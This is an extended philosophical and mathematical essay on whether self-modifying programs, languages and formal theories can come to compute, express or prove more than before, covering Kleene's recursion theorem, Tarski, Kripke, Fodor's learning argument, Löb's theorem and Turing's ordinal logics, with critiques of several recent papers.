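"On input x, take the text in the gap and call it y. Put a copy of y into the gap in y, and call the result z. Then compute f(z, x)."

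We now put a copy of B into the gap in B and call the resulting program e. When e runs, y is B. Putting B into its own gap gives e, so z is e, and e computes f(e, x).

For example, let f(p, x) be the text of program p with the rule x added. The theorem then gives a program that takes a proposed rule, produces its own text with the rule added, and can hand control to the result. The program can extend itself in this sense without being given a description of itself from outside.

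Keller relies on Ammon's argument about productive sets. A set A is productive if there is a computable function ψ that takes the number i of any program listing only members of A and returns a member ψ(i) that the program does not list. The programs that halt on every input form such a set, and the negated diagonal gives the member missing from the list. Ammon concludes that program number i "cannot use its own Gödel number i to produce the result ψ(i)".

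By Kleene's theorem, a program can obtain its own number i and start computing ψ(i). But, as with the negated diagonal earlier, it cannot add the result to its own list and keep the list correct. The earlier paper *An Effective Procedure for Computing "Uncomputable" Functions* (2013) is closer to the truth, because it claims that a formal system cannot contain both a reference to itself and an extension of its lists by productive functions. That is a limit on correct lists. Without the part about extending lists, it becomes the false claim that a formal system cannot contain a reference to itself.

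A program can still extend its list repeatedly. It can start with the text of a correct listing program, construct the diagonal of that program's list, write a second listing program that includes the diagonal, construct the diagonal of the second list, and so on. By alternating between these listing programs, it can print the items on every list, all of them correct. But a single program does all of this, and its combined list doesn't include its own diagonal.

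Ammon also offers a proof that "creative systems", which perceive existing programs and apply ψ to them, produce sequences that no program can produce. If some program P produced the sequence, the proof goes, the creative system would apply ψ to P and get an item that P misses. This works only if the system perceives P. Someone could write a program that imitates Ammon's computer and camera, and keep it out of the camera's view. The creative system would then never apply ψ to it, so there would be no contradiction. If the camera did see the program, the system would be responding to a new input. Because ψ is computable, an imitation given the same input would respond in the same way, so any advantage over programs would have to come from what the camera sees.

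### Kampis on the level that never changes

Kampis, in *Computability, Self-Reference, and Self-Amendment*, accepts that programs can partly modify themselves. LISP programs can alter their own text as they run, but the LISP interpreter stays the same. A more sophisticated program might also change its interpreter, and then the operating system, but it would eventually reach the processor chip, which works the way its makers built it. Kampis concludes that an algorithm can never completely modify itself. He gives Suber's game Nomic as a related case, since only the players, who are outside the rule set, change its rules.

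Kampis nevertheless thinks that some natural systems, including living things, may modify themselves completely. He therefore suggests that self-modification involves mechanisms that are not algorithmic. He thinks computers cannot do this because their programs can be separated from their hardware, whereas a biological system might define itself through its own physical processes.

His description of the levels in a computer is right, but his conclusion that biological self-modification is non-algorithmic needs the further premise that some of the physics involved is uncomputable. Suppose a robot could rebuild its own processor. No part of its hardware would be permanent, but the rebuilding would still obey physical laws. If a program can compute how those laws change the robot from one moment to the next, it can serve as Step in the simulation argument, and one fixed program can reproduce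 everything the robot does. The lack of a boundary between hardware and software is therefore not enough to show that self-modification is non-algorithmic.

Kampis's argument also does not conflict with Kleene's theorem, because they concern different kinds of self-reference. For Kampis, a completely self-referential system defines all its own terms without any outside interpreter. He compares this to learning English only from explanations in English, which a newcomer could not begin to understand. Kleene's program has its own text but still needs a machine to run it, so Kampis would call its self-reference partial. The closure argument requires the stronger claim that even partial self-modification cannot produce new rules, and the grammar with declarations is a counterexample to that claim.

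Kampis also claims that every finite recursive program is equivalent to a "straight" program, a fixed sequence of elementary operations without recursion. This is too strong for programs whose running time depends on the input. A program that copies strings of any length needs more steps for longer strings, so no fixed sequence can copy them all. The simulation argument provides a program whose text is fixed but which may repeat its instructions any number of times.

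### Buono's theorem about finite systems

Buono defends the closure argument with a theorem about systems of rewriting rules. A system has finitely many variables, function symbols, rules and starting expressions. Each rule replaces expressions of one form with expressions of another. Buono calls a term frozen if it contains a constant that the rules do not mention and no rule can rewrite the parts containing it. The theorem makes four main claims about every consistent system that can encode its own formulas as numbers:

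- A "limit proposition", which asserts that the system has frozen terms, is true.
- The system can neither prove nor refute this proposition.
- It can neither prove nor refute a self-referential sentence that asserts such a limit.
- Every consistent extension has an undecided sentence of the same kind.

Buono's example of the limit proposition does not satisfy the paper's definitions. Its rules are 0 + x → x and s(x) + y → s(x + y), where s(x) is the number after x. Its starting expressions are 0, s(0), s(s(0)) and so on, although the definition allows only finitely many. Buono then adds two constants, a and b, and observes that no rule rewrites a + b. But the limit proposition requires a frozen term that the system can derive. Neither rule applies to any starting expression, so the system derives only the starting expressions, none of which contains a or b. The proposition is therefore false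 in this example. Buono says a + b can't be derived because a and b are outside the system's vocabulary, but the definition of such constants places them inside it.

A later version of the argument does not use these constants, but it relies on the false claim that a finite set of rules must leave some term that no rule can rewrite. The reason given is that the rules can begin with only finitely many symbols, but the system also has only finitely many function symbols. Adding an idle rule for each, such as 0 → 0, s(x) → s(x) and x + y → x + y, gives every term a rule that applies to it without changing what the system derives. Encoding further symbols as numbers does not avoid this problem, since the codes are terms built from the old symbols.

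Even where unrewritable terms exist, the second claim fails. Buono argues that the system cannot prove that a term escapes all the rules, because the rules act on terms and cannot express facts about rules. But the proof also depends on Gödel coding, which lets the system express such facts. Confirming that no rule applies to a particular term only requires comparing the term and its parts with a finite list of left-hand sides, and a system with enough arithmetic can prove the result of any such check. In this version, the limit proposition is therefore either false, as in the system with idle rules, or provable.

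Buono defines derivability as decidable, which also conflicts with the theorem. If derivability were decidable, a system with enough arithmetic would prove every true claim that a formula is derivable and refute every false one. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "G is not derivable". If the system derives G, it proves that G is derivable and so contradicts itself. If it does not derive G, it proves that G is not derivable. That is equivalent to G, so the system derives G after all. So derivability cannot be decidable in any consistent system of this kind.

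The standard proof of Gödel's theorem avoids these errors. It shows that a consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its Gödel sentence. Showing that the system cannot refute the sentence either requires a stronger assumption, such as that everything the system proves about numbers is true. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser constructed a different self-referential sentence, which a consistent system of this kind can neither prove nor refute. The last two claims hold if Rosser's sentence replaces Buono's. They do not show that extending a system never helps, and Buono concedes that each extended system may prove the sentence its predecessor left undecided.

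Buono also claims that an AI system could check but not originate a theorem about its own limits. Peano arithmetic is a counterexample. The logician Martin Davis, in a passage that Ammon quotes, points out that Gödel's theorem is an ordinary statement of number theory that Peano arithmetic can prove. A simple program that lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic will therefore eventually print, without being given it first, a coded statement that Peano arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. Ammon also describes a program that proved Gödel's theorem automatically using fairly elementary heuristics.

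Buono answers the objection that AI systems learn by saying that each change to a system's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, creates a new system with its own undecided sentence. But if each change creates a new system, then one system can produce another with different rules, and a theorem about what each can prove does not rule that out. If we instead count the training program and all the successive weights as one system, the simulation argument applies, and any limit from Gödel's theorem applies to everything that combined system ever proves.

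## Can a language come to say more than it could before?

A program that rewrites its own rules can compute only what some fixed program could also compute. This limit on computation does not by itself limit what a system's language can express, because a language can define sets that no program can decide. For example, the formula "there is a number t such that program x halts within t steps" defines the set of programs that halt. Arithmetic can express this formula, but no program can correctly determine for every x whether it holds.

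### Why arithmetic cannot define its own truth

The Polish logician Alfred Tarski established the basic limit on expressive power. His theorem states that no formula of arithmetic holds of exactly the codes of the true sentences of arithmetic. He worked it out in a monograph on truth, which appeared in Polish in 1933 and in German in 1935, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Semantic Theory of Truth*.

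To prove it, suppose that some formula True(x) did this. The diagonal construction works for any property that arithmetic can express, so we can apply it to "is not true" and obtain a sentence D such that

D ↔ not True(⌜D⌝).

If D is true, the right-hand side is also true, so True(x) does not hold of D's code even though D is true. If D is false, the right-hand side is also false, so True(x) holds of D's code even though D is false. Either way True(x) misclassifies D, so no formula does what we supposed True(x) does.

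The formula Prov, by contrast, defines the provable sentences of a formal system. Truth and provability in arithmetic are therefore different properties, which is one way to see why Gödel's incompleteness theorems hold.

Tarski's theorem rules out a single arithmetic formula that defines truth for every sentence of arithmetic, but arithmetic can define truth for parts of its own language. One such part consists of sentences that begin "there is a number x such that", followed by a condition that a program can check. Such a sentence is true exactly when a search for x succeeds, and arithmetic can express that. The theorem applies to classical languages, in which every predicate either holds or fails to hold of each object. Kripke (1975) stresses in *Outline of a Theory of Truth* that it does not prohibit self-reference.

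### A hierarchy of languages

*The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics* (Tarski, 1944) applies the distinction between object level and meta-level to languages by defining truth for an object language in a metalanguage. Repeating this step produces a series of languages. Let L₀ be the language of arithmetic. L₁ adds a predicate T₁ that holds of the codes of the true sentences of L₀. Tarski's theorem applies to L₁ too, so no formula of L₁ defines truth for L₁. L₂ adds a predicate T₂ that defines it, and so on. Each language after L₀ can define truth for the one before it, which the earlier language cannot do for itself.

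A short program can print the formation rules for each of these languages in turn, along with truth axioms like those described earlier for Peano arithmetic. The new vocabulary therefore does not require an inventive outsider. No program can list all the sentences to which T₁ applies, but no program can list all the truths of L₀ either, and a program can still use L₀.

Kripke doubted that the hierarchy describes ordinary speech, which has one word "true" rather than a series of them. In one of his examples, John Dean claims that everything Richard Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon claims the same about Dean. In Tarski's hierarchy, a sentence can only be about the truth of sentences at lower levels, so at most one of these claims can cover the other. Yet we can often tell which claim is true. Suppose Dean has said something else about Watergate that is true, which makes Nixon's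 claim false. If everything else Nixon has said about Watergate is also false, then Dean's claim is true.

Kripke also objected that nobody had properly defined languages at levels above every finite one. In the series "snow is white", "'snow is white' is true", "'"snow is white" is true' is true" and so on, each sentence belongs to some finite level, but a claim that all of them are true requires one of these higher levels.

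### Kripke's language with its own truth predicate

Kripke's alternative uses a single predicate T, which can apply to sentences that contain T. To allow this, he lets T be undefined for some sentences. He mainly uses rules from Stephen Kleene to evaluate sentences with undefined parts. "A or B" is true if at least one part is true, even if the other is undefined. It is false if both parts are false, and otherwise undefined. "Not A" is undefined whenever A is. A sentence about all numbers is true if every instance is true, false if some instance is false, and otherwise undefined.

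The construction fills in T by stages:

1. At stage 0, T is undefined for every sentence. Sentences without T, such as 2+2=4, get their ordinary truth values.
2. At stage 1, T holds of the sentences that were true at stage 0 and fails to hold of those that were false. The sentence "'2+2=4' is true" now comes out true.
3. Each later stage updates T in the same way, using the values from the stage before.
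4. After all the finite stages comes a stage at which T keeps every value it has received so far. A sentence stating that the whole series beginning with 2+2=4 is true now comes out true. The process then continues from there.

Under Kleene's rules, giving T a value where it had none never changes the value of a sentence that already has one, so the set of decided sentences can only grow. Since the sentences of the language form a set, the process must eventually run out of new ones to decide. T is then true of exactly the true sentences and false of exactly the false ones. Kripke calls this a fixed point, because another round changes nothing. *Minimising Disquotational Truth* (2026) gives a compact version, in which an operator takes any candidate set of truths to the set of sentences that are true when T has that set as its extension. The smallest fixed point is the smallest set that the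 operator leaves unchanged.

Kripke calls a sentence grounded if it has a truth value in the smallest fixed point. Dean's and Nixon's claims are grounded given suitable facts about their other statements, and nobody has to assign them levels in advance. The language also contains all of Tarski's finite levels, so a single partial predicate can replace an endless series of complete ones. For instance, one can define T₁(x) as "x is a sentence without T, and T(x)".

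No program could carry out this construction, because stage 0 already settles every sentence of arithmetic and the process then continues past all the finite stages. Mathematicians number such stages with ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. Kripke reports that, for arithmetic, the process ends at the first ordinal whose ordering no program can compute. His result shows that a language with its own truth predicate exists, but it does not give a procedure a machine could use to work out what is true.

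Kripke's process leaves some sentences without a value, such as "this sentence is true". If the process starts with T already true of that sentence, it reaches a different fixed point, in which the sentence is true. Starting with T false of it makes the sentence false. The Liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", has no value in any fixed point, because it would need the same value as the claim that the Liar is true, and it is the negation of that claim.

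From outside the language, we can say that the Liar is not true, because the process never makes it true. Within the language, "the Liar is not true" is equivalent to the Liar and is therefore also undefined. "Closing off" T, which means making it false of every sentence for which it was undefined, makes "the Liar is not true" true. But the Liar then becomes true as well, while T is still false of it, so T no longer defines truth for the language that contains it. A correct definition again requires a metalanguage. Kripke wrote that the "ghost of the Tarski hierarchy" remained.

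*Comparing truth theories based on Weak and Strong Kleene logic* (2018) finds a similar gap for a narrower notion of groundedness, based on rules that leave a compound sentence undefined whenever any part is. In Kripke's smallest fixed point, a formula is true of every sentence grounded in this narrower sense, but it is not false of the ungrounded ones. The formula therefore cannot always be used to say truly that a sentence is not grounded.

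### When a new term adds expressive power

The proof that arithmetic cannot define truth relies on self-reference. In 1900 the Italian logician Alessandro Padoa described a more general way to show that a term cannot be defined from the rest of a theory's vocabulary. One finds two models of the theory that have the same objects and interpret the rest of the vocabulary in the same way, but interpret the term differently. A formula that uses only the rest of the vocabulary must give the same results in both models, so it cannot define the term.

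The even numbers provide an example. Start with the standard axioms for 0 and successor, and add a predicate Even with two axioms. The first states that 0 is even, and the second that a number is even exactly when its successor is not. For the ordinary whole numbers, these axioms settle which numbers are even. But the successor axioms also have models with additional objects, such as a chain with no beginning and no end:

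0, 1, 2, 3, … together with … a₋₂, a₋₁, a₀, a₁, a₂, …

We can count either a₀, a₂ and so on as even, or a₁, a₃ and so on. Both choices satisfy the axioms and agree on 0 and successor, so no formula in that vocabulary defines Even in this theory. The chain also explains why no such formula picks out the even numbers among just the ordinary ones. The successor axioms prove or disprove every sentence in their vocabulary, so such a formula would also have to alternate along the extra chain. But moving the whole chain along by one place leaves 0 and successor unchanged, so no formula in that vocabulary can hold of a₀ but not of a₁.

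In 1953 the Dutch logician Evert Beth proved that Padoa's method works for every undefinable term in a first-order theory. If the rest of the vocabulary cannot define a term, the theory has two models that differ only in how they interpret that term. So a new term adds expressive power to a first-order theory exactly when two such models exist. Otherwise, some formula in the old vocabulary defines the term, and the term is an abbreviation.

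The truth predicate from the second section passes this test. Arithmetic cannot define it, so by Beth's theorem there are two models with the same arithmetic but different sets of true codes. They differ only on extra "numbers", like the chain above, that count as codes of sentences in the models but do not encode any ordinary sentence.

### Fodor's argument about learning

A logician can add a term to a language by decision. In 1975 the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that a learner cannot gain expressive power by learning. He assumed that people think in an internal language, the language of thought, which has basic concepts and rules for combining them. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, trace how his argument developed over three decades. In premises, the 1975 version runs as follows:

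1. Learning a concept means forming hypotheses about what it applies to and testing them against evidence.
2. A learner can test a hypothesis only if the learner's language can state it.
3. A correct hypothesis about a concept states what the concept applies to, so a language that can state the hypothesis can already express the concept.
4. So no one can learn a language with more expressive power than the language they already have.

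The argument fits many laboratory experiments. In a typical one, people see examples and work out that a "dax" is anything small or red. They can consider this hypothesis only if they already have the concepts SMALL, RED and OR. Similarly, a Bayesian learner assigns each hypothesis a probability and revises it as evidence arrives, but the evidence does not add new hypotheses. Rule and Piantadosi apply the same reasoning to neural networks, because training selects among weight settings that the network's design already allows.

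Fodor allowed that people could acquire concepts in other ways, such as through brain surgery or a blow to the head. He did not count these as learning, because the cause has no rational connection to the content of the new concept. His argument therefore resembles the first three steps of the closure argument, with a non-rational cause as the outside source. In 1981 he added the claim that most single-word concepts are not built from simpler concepts, and concluded that even CARBURETOR is probably innate. He wrote that he was not convinced of this, and the 1975 argument does not depend on it.

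The psychologist Susan Carey offers the concept of number as a counterexample. On her account, children first learn the counting words as a list of empty placeholders. They then match the first few words to their representations of small sets of objects and generalise the match to the rest of the list. Carey calls this bootstrapping and argues that the resulting concepts go beyond anything the child could represent at the start.

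Rule and Piantadosi report two main criticisms. One, for which they cite Jacob Beck, is that Carey does not specify which analogies the child can consider. If the child's language already determines them all, the new concept was available from the start. Georges Rey similarly objects that children could already express number concepts in principle. In his view, bootstrapping increases their "functioning psychological expressive power" but not what their language can express. Carey replied that if the mere potential to form a concept counts as possessing it, the claim that children possess all their later concepts is "unproblematic, but empty".

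Which side is right depends partly on the child's first language of thought. First-order logic can express "there are exactly three things", and likewise for every other whole number, but it has no formula for "there are finitely many things". A child limited to that logic would gain expressive power by acquiring a general concept of finite number, but a child whose language could already express "add one, and repeat as often as needed" would not. Carey's account of counting does not establish which kind of language children start with.

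Fodor's second premise is also open to doubt, because a learner can introduce a term without defining it. Suppose a learner's language has only 0 and successor, and let s(x) stand for the successor of x. The learner adopts a new sign, +, with the rules

x + 0 = x and x + s(y) = s(x + y).

No formula in the old vocabulary defines +, because such a formula would let us define the even numbers, which the old vocabulary cannot do. The learner can test the rules for + without one. It can derive sums from the rules, compare them with what happens when it puts two piles of pebbles together, and drop the rules if the results don't match. The hypothesis it tests is a pair of sentences in the enlarged language that the old language could not state. Kim Sterelny proposed something similar for ordinary concepts. On this view, a student acquires MASS by taking up a new symbol and learning how it relates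 to force, acceleration and energy.

Fodor denied that such relations give a concept its content. He could also reply that the learner must already be able to write down and follow new rules, and that this wider capacity has not grown. This second reply is the same as the defence of step 1 that treats the whole program as the system. It may be correct, but it no longer concerns the language with 0 and successor, which did gain expressive power.

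### Rule and Piantadosi's three replies

Rule and Piantadosi respond to Fodor without relying on a special class of concepts. They first argue that human minds are Turing-universal, meaning they can in principle carry out any computation. Even very simple systems can have this property, such as Rule 110, which consists of eight instructions for updating a row of black and white squares. If concepts are computations, a universal mind can already express every possible concept. Rule and Piantadosi acknowledge that this "does not refute any specific premise" of Fodor's. It even supports his conclusion that learning cannot increase what a mind can express in principle.

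The claim that no power is left to gain confuses expressing with computing. A universal machine can run every program, but if it reasons in a classical language with enough arithmetic, that language cannot define truth for its own sentences. Rule and Piantadosi could answer that having a concept of arithmetical truth only requires following certain rules for the word "true", which a program can do. But a machine could be able to follow such rules before any formula in its language defined truth. Adopting the rules would then give its language more expressive power in the logician's sense, without changing which computations the machine could perform.

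They next reply to the 1981 claim that most concepts have no parts. They argue that every computation breaks down into simpler ones in some universal system, and that the parts need not be concepts. A letter in a computer file, for example, is made of bits, not of simpler letters. This undermines the inference from "CARBURETOR has no definition in terms of other concepts" to "CARBURETOR is innate". It does not affect the 1975 argument, because if the mind can assemble a concept from parts it already has, it could already express that concept.

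They then propose that possessing a concept is a matter of degree. Let T(c) be the number of bits needed to specify concept c, and R(c) the number that the learner must still get from its surroundings in order to represent it. The degree of possession is

T(c) − R(c).

Rule and Piantadosi illustrate the idea with word processors that can all produce the text of *The Hobbit*, which they estimate to contain 587,000 bits of information. With an ordinary keyboard, the user has to supply nearly all of it. If the program also has an unlabelled button for each of the nineteen chapters, the user only has to press the buttons in the right order, which takes about 57 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the 19! possible orders. For a program with a button for each of the book's 4,850 sentences, they give a figure of 36,316 bits and conclude that it possesses 94% of the text. However, that figure is a natural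 logarithm. The value in bits is about 52,400, which lowers the degree of possession to 91%. The correction does not affect their argument that programs able to produce the same texts can differ greatly in how much the user has to supply.

These replies accept Fodor's theorem, at least for learners with a fixed language and unlimited resources, but deny that it is important. They are persuasive about real learners, which have little memory and time. Fodor knew about these limits and thought them theoretically uninteresting. But a theory that treats a concept as already available when no learner could assemble it within a lifetime leaves out most of what needs explaining about learning.

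### Named abstractions and limited search

Rule and Piantadosi describe a mind that can combine at most five symbols at a time, so it cannot express a concept that takes six. If the mind names two groups of three symbols each, it can express the same concept with two symbols. A mind without the limit could already express everything the names make possible.

Library learning applies this idea to computer programs. A system solves a set of problems by searching for short programs, looks for pieces of code that recur in the solutions, and adds them to its language as named functions. It then searches again in the enlarged language. Rule and Piantadosi cite an early example, DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021.

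Naming useful pieces of a program can make the whole program much faster to find. Suppose a language has ten basic symbols, and a system tries every string of symbols in order of length. To be sure of finding a program twelve symbols long, it may have to try about 1.1 trillion strings. At a million strings per second, this takes almost thirteen days. Now suppose the program consists of three pieces of four symbols each, and each piece solves an easier problem. Finding a piece takes at most 11,110 tries. Once the system has given each piece its own symbol, the language has thirteen symbols and the program is three symbols long, so finding it takes at most 2,379 more tries. At the same speed, the entire search takes less than a twentieth of a second.

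Adding names also makes some programs harder to find. With thirteen symbols to choose from, finding a twelve-symbol program that uses none of the three named pieces means searching about 23 times as many strings as before. A library therefore helps only if its abstractions suit the problems that come next. Aryal's 2026 comparison of proof libraries, described earlier, suggests that AI systems still choose abstractions less well than people do.

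Rule and Piantadosi conclude that such naming increases the expressive power of a learner with limited resources. It does increase what the learner can express at a given moment, but the set of concepts the learner could reach through some series of namings is still fixed by its basic symbols, its memory limit and its method of choosing names, unless it receives new input. Rule and Piantadosi note that Turing considered this puzzle in 1950, when he asked how a learning machine's rules could change if they completely described its behaviour. He answered that the rules that change are "of a rather less pretentious kind" than the permanent ones.

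### Does new meaning require a higher level?

A language can also gain expressive power by connecting new symbols to things in the world. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols get meaning from something other than more symbols. In the preprint *A Unified Formal Theory on the Logical Limits of Symbol Grounding*, Liu (2025) claims to prove that no general rule inside a system can make all the new connections the system needs. Liu argues that some must be "meta-level" updates from outside, and that no fixed algorithm can manage them.

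In Liu's model, some symbols are grounded from the start and others have definitions. A symbol is groundable if its chain of definitions contains at least one grounded symbol. Liu also applies this notion to sentences, and uses the diagonal construction to build a sentence P equivalent to "P is not groundable". Liu argues in the preprint that every consistent system with finitely many grounded symbols proves P, and that P is not groundable.

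The proof assumes that P cannot be groundable, because the system would then prove "not P" and so be inconsistent. But a system that proves "not P" is inconsistent only if it also proves P. Groundable sentences can be false, just as "snow is black" is meaningful and false. Suppose the symbol 0 is grounded, and that a sentence's definition includes the symbols it contains. P contains a numeral built from 0, so P is groundable and false, and the system can refute it without contradiction.

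Liu's argument for meta-level updates has two cases. The first concerns a symbol for an experience that the system has not yet had. By definition this symbol lies outside the system, so Liu concludes that no internal rule can produce a command containing it. But a rule can create symbols that it does not mention. The instruction in the grammar with declarations added names that appeared nowhere in the original rules. A program connected to a camera can also follow the rule "when an image matches no stored symbol, create an unused symbol and link it to the image". The image comes from outside, but the rule for linking it to a symbol was already in the program.

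In the second case, a rule connects P to a symbol that is already grounded. This makes P groundable and therefore false, although the system had proved it. Liu calls this a contradiction, but the argument depends on the earlier theorem, which fails. It also confuses two states of the system, because P described the definitions before the update. Similarly, if a program records that a file has three lines and then adds a fourth, the outdated record does not make the program's logic inconsistent.

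Liu's final theorem is about a separate algorithm that decides which connections to make. Liu correctly observes that this algorithm and the original system together form one larger system with fixed rules, but then applies the theorem about P to it, so the flaw in that theorem carries over. Liu also treats the larger system as static, but fixed rules can keep adding grounded symbols as long as new images arrive as input.

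Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, asks how anything comes to represent the world in the first place. Wu separates this question from symbol grounding, which starts with a system that has symbols, and from concept learning, which starts with one that already has meaningful representations. Wu argues that the main theories of mind, including the language of thought, at some point assume a system that already represents the world when they try to explain how the first one arose. The camera program does not answer Wu's question, because its designer has already decided that its symbols stand for images. It shows only that a system with some meaningful symbols can acquire more by following a rule it already has.

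## Can a theory come to prove more than it could before?

New symbols let a language express more, but a theory needs new axioms to prove more about its original subject. Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, and their proofs give particular statements that one could add as axioms.

### What Gödel and Löb proved

Gödel's theorems apply to any consistent theory T that contains a modest amount of arithmetic and whose axioms can be listed by a program. The first theorem, in Rosser's stronger form, is that some sentence can be neither proved nor refuted in T. The second is that T does not prove Con(T), the sentence "no number codes a derivation of 0=1 in T".

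The usual proof of the second theorem also needs T's provability formula to behave in certain ways. Matthews (1992), in *Reflection in Logical Systems*, gives the three conditions that Martin Löb identified. If we write □A for "T proves A", they are:

- If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- T proves that □(A → B) and □A together imply □B.
- T proves that □A implies □□A.

In 1955 Löb used them to prove a more general result. If T proves □A → A, then T already proves A. The proof uses the diagonal construction to find a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "□L → A":

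1. Suppose that T proves □A → A.
2. T proves L → (□L → A). By the first two conditions, it also proves □L → (□□L → □A).
3. By the third condition, T proves □L → □□L. It therefore proves □L → □A and, given the supposition, □L → A.
4. But L is equivalent to □L → A, so T proves L.
5. By the first condition, T now proves □L. With step 3, it proves A.

The second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when A is 0=1. Since T refutes 0=1, Con(T) is equivalent to □(0=1) → 0=1. If T proved this implication, it would also prove 0=1 and be inconsistent.

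A reflection principle asserts that whatever T proves is true. T cannot define truth for its own sentences, so the simplest version, called the local reflection principle, consists of infinitely many axioms, one for each sentence A, of the form □A → A ("if T proves A, then A"). By Löb's theorem, T proves such an instance only when it already proves A, so the instances it proves are of no use. AI agents that have to trust their successors face a related difficulty, called the "Löbian obstacle".

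Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, shows that the first condition alone prevents a consistent theory from proving the whole principle. Let G be a Gödel sentence, which T proves equivalent to "not □G". If T also proved □G → G, then in T the assumption □G would imply both G and not-G, so T would prove "not □G". T would therefore prove the equivalent sentence G and, by the first condition, □G, which would make T inconsistent.

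### Adding what a theory cannot derive

These theorems limit what T can derive, but a program can still extend T. Given a program that lists T's axioms, a second program can write out the formula □ for T, and then list those axioms together with □A → A for every sentence A. Matthews quotes the American logician Solomon Feferman, who defines a reflection principle as a description of a procedure for adding axioms to any given set. The enlarged theory proves that T's theorems are true, in the sense that it has every instance of □A → A. It does not prove the same about its own theorems, because Löb's theorem also applies to it.

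A stronger version, the uniform reflection principle, covers all the numerical instances of a formula at once. For each formula A(x), it adds the axiom

for every number x, if T proves A(x), then A(x).

The difference matters because T may prove A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on without proving that A(x) holds for every x. If T can also prove that every instance is provable in T, adding uniform reflection to T makes the general statement provable.

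Adding uniform reflection, a mechanical step, can turn a weak theory into a much stronger one. Elementary arithmetic has addition, multiplication and exponentiation, but allows induction only for simple formulas that a program can check. Nicolai and Piazza (2018), in *The Implicit Commitment of Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core*, cite a 1968 result by Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy that adding uniform reflection to this theory has the same effect as allowing induction for every formula, which gives Peano arithmetic. It is easy to see why reflection yields induction. For any formula A, let B(n) be the statement "if A(0) holds, and A(k) always implies A(k+1), then A(n) holds". For any particular n, elementary arithmetic proves B(n) by going from A(0) to A(1), then to A(2), and so on up to A(n). It can also prove that such a derivation exists for every n. Uniform reflection then gives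 "B(n) for every n", which is induction for A.

The procedure is safe if T is sound, meaning that everything it proves about numbers is true. A sound T is consistent, so Con(T) is true and T + Con(T) is sound too. Consistency alone is not enough, as Halbach shows with Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". The added axiom is false, but the theory is consistent by the second incompleteness theorem. It also proves its own inconsistency, so adding its consistency statement produces a contradiction.

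### Repeating the addition past every finite stage

In his 1939 work on ordinal logics, Turing examined what happens if one keeps adding such axioms. The first few theories in the series are T, T + Con(T), and that theory plus its own consistency statement. If T is sound, each is strictly stronger than the one before. Combining all the theories in this series gives another theory, which also cannot prove its own consistency. Continuing from there requires ordinals to number the stages after the finite ones, as in Kripke's construction.

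The finite ordinals are 0, 1, 2 and so on. The next ordinal after all of them is ω, followed by ω+1, ω+2 and so on. The next after all of those is ω+ω, also written ω·2. ω·3 comes later, and ω² comes after all such multiples. Ordinals such as 3 and ω+1 come directly after another ordinal, while those such as ω and ω² come after a series with no last member and are called limits.

One can picture an infinite ordinal as a way of lining up the whole numbers. Putting 0 after all the others, as in 1, 2, 3, …, 0, gives a line of type ω+1. Putting all the even numbers before all the odd numbers gives ω·2. A line represents an ordinal only if it is well-ordered, which means that it is impossible to keep stepping backwards along it forever. The line …, 3, 2, 1, 0 is not well-ordered. Many of the lines that represent ordinals are computable, meaning that a program can compute which of any two numbers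 comes first.

The progression of theories then has three rules:

- T(0) = T.
- T(α+1) = T(α) + Con(T(α)).
- If λ is a limit, T(λ) contains all the axioms of the theories T(α) for α below λ.

Suppose a program generates the theories along some path through this progression. A second program can then run through all the derivations in these theories and print their theorems, so together the theories amount to a single formal system, U. If U is consistent, Con(U) is true, but U does not prove it. One can extend the path by adding Con(U), but if a program generates the longer path, the same argument applies to it. No computable path therefore captures every arithmetical truth. Similarly, the program described earlier could keep adding diagonals to its list, but the combined list never contained its own diagonal. Gregory Chaitin later found a version of the limit on computable paths that is based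 on the length of programs.

In *The Abstract Theory of Self-Reproduction* (1964), the logician John Myhill applied this idea to machines that build other machines. He described an endless line of machines in which each proves more than its parent. In one simple design, the first machine has the axioms of T. It prints the theorems of T and builds a copy of itself with T + Con(T) in place of T. Kleene's recursion theorem ensures that the machine can obtain its own text to copy. If T is sound, every child proves all its parent's theorems and at least one more, and no person has to supply the new axiom.

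This is a counterexample to the claim that a machine can't build another machine that proves more than it does. But the first machine's program determines the whole line of machines. Another program could take that program as input and list everything that any descendant will ever prove, which is the theory T(ω). No machine in the line proves Con(T(ω)). The design also needs a sound starting theory. With Halbach's example as T, the first child would be inconsistent, so it would prove every sentence, including 0=1.

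### Complete progressions and their hidden information

Turing proved that for every true universal statement, some version of T(ω+1) proves it. A universal statement is a claim that every number has some property a program can check, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. T(ω+1) has several versions because it includes the sentence Con(T(ω)), and writing that sentence requires choosing a program that lists the axioms of T(ω). The rules above leave this choice open, as Walsh (2021) points out in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*.

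A simplified example shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose that Goldbach's conjecture is true, and consider a program R that lists the axioms of T(ω). Before printing each axiom, R checks whether the next even number is the sum of two primes, and if it is not, R prints 0=1 as an extra axiom. Since the conjecture is true, this never happens, and R prints exactly the axioms of T(ω). But T can prove that if the conjecture were false, R would print 0=1 and its list would be inconsistent. T together with the axiom "R's list is consistent" therefore proves Goldbach's conjecture.

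In the strict form of the progression, R can only name theories in the series, so it cannot print 0=1. If it finds a counterexample, it names T(ω+1) instead. T(ω) would then contain its own consistency statement and, by the second incompleteness theorem, would be inconsistent, just as if R had printed 0=1.

The proof does not depend on the consistency statements at the finite stages. The information is in R, because nobody could know that R lists the right axioms without knowing that Goldbach's conjecture is true. Turing recognized this in a passage that Walsh quotes, where he wrote that the theorem "as usual is of no value" because choosing a suitable description already assumes the statement one wants to prove. No single choice works for every true universal statement, since the resulting theory does not prove its own consistency statement, which is itself universal.

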